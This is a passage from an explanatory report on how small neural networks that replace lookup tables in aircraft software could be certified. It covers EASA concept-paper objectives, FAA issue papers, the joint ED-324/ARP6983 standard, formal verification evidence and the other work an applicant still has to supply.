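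The applicant must then qualify the solver or the sweep program, which belongs in one of the lower two rows. At TQL-5, the applicant mainly has to state what the tool must do and test that it does so. Solvers have given wrong answers in competitions, so these tests would have to be thorough. If the solver records its proofs, the applicant could qualify a small proof checker instead. A sweep program may be only a few dozen lines long, which makes it the easiest of these tools to qualify.

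### The objectives in EASA's concept paper

EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02 (2024), adds learning-process objectives that DO-178C lacks. The LM objectives concern training and the trained network, and the IMP objectives concern the version that runs on the aircraft.

Under LM-04, the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". These bounds come from learning theory, and one of them still allowed an ACAS Xu network a failure rate of up to 11%. In the concept paper, a bound is a limit on the gap between E_in, the average error on the training data, and E_out, the expected error in operation. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. EASA suggests deriving the bounds from a large separate test set until sharper ones exist for neural networks.

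A whole-domain result gives a much stronger bound on the gap between E_in and E_out. If |N(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in B, both errors lie between 0 and ε, so the gap is at most ε, with δ = 0, for any distribution of inputs within B. Suppose the developers trained the x² network only on 0, 0.5 and 1, where its error is zero. Its average error in operation would be 0.042 for uniform inputs and 0.0625, the most any distribution could give, for a long cruise at x = 0.25. However, the concept paper's suggestions for LM-04 are all statistical, so the applicant would need the agency's agreement to use a whole-domain result instead.

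LM-10 calls for requirements-based verification of the trained model. EASA recommends doing this with tests and an analysis showing that the test cases cover all the requirements. Since testing is only a recommendation, a solver's proof could meet the objective for the requirement it covers. Any other requirements on the network still need their own evidence.

IMP-11 calls for the same verification once the network is part of the deployed software, and the concept paper describes requirements-based testing as "necessary" at this stage. The tests have to run on the target computer and then in the surrounding subsystem with representative interfaces, including those to the sensors, so a solver's proof alone is not enough. A sweep on the flight computer is both requirements-based and exhaustive, so it should satisfy the target-computer part for the matching requirement. At a millisecond per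 evaluation, sweeping all 2.15 million HCAS states would take about 36 minutes. The subsystem tests still depend on sampling because the sensors' raw signals are usually too varied to enumerate.

The comparison also helps with several neighbouring objectives:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What the comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12 | Verify the trained network's stability over its whole operating domain | A limit on how far the output can move, derived below |
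| LM-16 and IMP-12 | Confirm that verification is complete, covering all pairs of operating parameters | A sweep covers every combination, not only pairs |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft has preserved the network's properties | The same check, repeated on the converted network |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training and verification platforms | The objective does not apply if the complete verification runs on the target |

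For LM-12, take two nearby inputs x and z. The network is within ε of the reference function at both, so

|N(x) − N(z)| ≤ |g(x) − g(z)| + 2ε

If noise changes x by up to 0.004, x² changes by at most 0.008, and the comparison with x² then limits the change in the network's output to 0.133. The true limit is 0.006, so the comparison is weak evidence of stability. The network's Lipschitz constant is much better evidence because it gives a limit of 0.006 here.

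The concept paper normally expects test data to come from the real world where possible, but for surrogate models, such as these networks, it allows test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity model. For LM-13, which covers robustness in adverse conditions, it describes formal methods as promising but apparently limited to local evaluations. That was already too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, since the first ACAS Xu safety net had covered 304,000 boxes in 2021, though at fixed speeds.

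EASA's limit on criticality applies even when the verification result is strong. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning parts are below levels A and B. Cofer's earlier view that networks with a few bounded inputs could support level A functions therefore goes beyond what EASA will initially accept.

### Where the European rules stand

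Issue 02 is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the project will deal with a novel issue. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

The formal rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, and was planned for 2026 according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* (Avionics and Testing Innovations, 2025).

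EASA (2026) published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 applications, in which a human may be remote or absent. The levels depend on the human's role, not the size of the network. A network that recommends a manoeuvre to a pilot would probably be Level 1, but one that turns an unmanned aircraft by itself could be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.

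The announcement presents Issue 03 as building on Issue 02 but does not map the old objectives to the new ones. The wording or numbering of LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11 may have changed. Until the agency adopts a final text, an applicant should cite the issue number with each objective and agree on both with the agency.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA works from individual applications towards general rules. For anything that existing methods do not cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance, which the FAA records in an Issue Paper. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will be for learned AI.

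The best-documented case closely resembles a table replacement. Collins Aerospace used a compact network in place of a computationally intensive algorithm in a function that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. It described the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved an Issue Paper that sets out how such evidence can meet the requirements of several equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, stress that the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements in full.

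In meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six characteristics for which applicants should define requirements and supply evidence. A whole-domain comparison bears on all of them:

| Characteristic | Evidence from the comparison |
|---|---|
| Precision | The error limit ε, for every input in B |
| Behaviour | The permitted output throughout B, plus a defined rule for inputs outside it |
| Expected error | At most ε, for any distribution of inputs in B |
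| Level of confidence | No sampling error, though the tools may still be wrong |
| Sensitivity | A limit on changes in the output, preferably from a Lipschitz constant |
| Data completeness | Reference values available throughout B |

Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing before the end of 2025, expected its first release in mid-2026. It will cover only levels C and D, because the working group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Kirov still described the standard as under development in a keynote at the DATE 2026 conference, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, and it is unclear whether the group met its target.

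EASA worries that the draft standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking. The FAA objects that the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the finished product. A whole-domain comparison suits the FAA's preference because it evaluates the finished network and hardly depends on how the developers trained it.

Neither authority appears to have a separate category for small or simple networks. Both require a network to be trained before it enters service, and EASA does not currently accept applications that continue to learn in operation. The joint standard limits its scope by assurance level, so a 300-neuron network and a much larger one at level C would presumably face the same objectives. In practice, the small network's advantage is that its developers can produce stronger evidence.

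### Recommendations on formal methods

Neither of the two industry studies recommends a particular way to prove a network correct. EASA says in its summary of ForMuLA, the project on the bearing-life network, that the report is meant to motivate opportunities from a theoretical perspective and does not recommend specific methods or tools. The project's results also contributed to the MLEAP study. An applicant can cite ForMuLA to show that the agency takes such methods seriously, but not as approval of a given solver.

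*AFE 87* (2020) came from AVSI, a research consortium whose members on the project included the FAA, NASA, Airbus and Boeing. It groups its recommendations under the life cycle, data sets, robustness, safety assurance, runtime assurance and interpretability, with no separate group for formal methods. It concludes that the first uses in commercial aviation will be limited to systems that stop learning before they enter service. For safety during operation, it relies mainly on a monitor that detects out-of-bounds behaviour and intercepts it in time.

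More recent work puts more emphasis on formal methods, and Kirov expects them to play a large role in putting machine learning on board aircraft. But the level D cases rely on tests, and Christensen and colleagues cite a review concluding that no single method is sufficient at all levels of criticality. For an advisory function at level D, a proof may take more effort than it saves. A proof is more valuable at level C, where the conventional argument is harder to make.

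### What the applicant still has to supply

The comparison leaves a good deal of other work:

- Input limits. The applicant has to show that B contains every input the aircraft can produce, and define what the software does with anything else.
- Data records. EASA expects the applicant to keep the training, validation and test data under configuration control, together with the tools that transformed them. For a table replacement, the exact version of the table belongs in the same records.
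- Operational tests. These cover the sensors, the connections to other software, memory use and the longest time the program can take.
- Runtime checks. The software has to detect invalid inputs, and may need a fallback. The European guidance also calls for data recording, to monitor the system in service and to investigate accidents.
- Explanations. Engineers need enough information to investigate faults, and pilots need to understand what an advisory means and when not to rely on it.
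- Control of changes. A new processor or compiler requires an impact analysis, and retraining requires a new comparison.

A monitor of the kind AVSI describes is easy to build for the inputs, because checking a value against two limits takes almost no time. Monitoring the output is harder, because a range check would catch a fuel reading above the tank's capacity but not one within range that is wrong by 60 kg. Catching that error requires the reference value, and the aircraft carries a network because it has no room for the full table. A safety net avoids this problem because it needs reference values only where the network is known to fail.

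There is no report of an authority certifying a network that replaces a known function on the basis of a whole-domain check. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI-based traffic detection system that might receive certification early in 2026, but it does not confirm that it did, and detecting traffic is a different task from reproducing a table. The closest case is the Collins network, for which the FAA has agreed on what evidence it would accept, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report a certificate for a product that contains the network.
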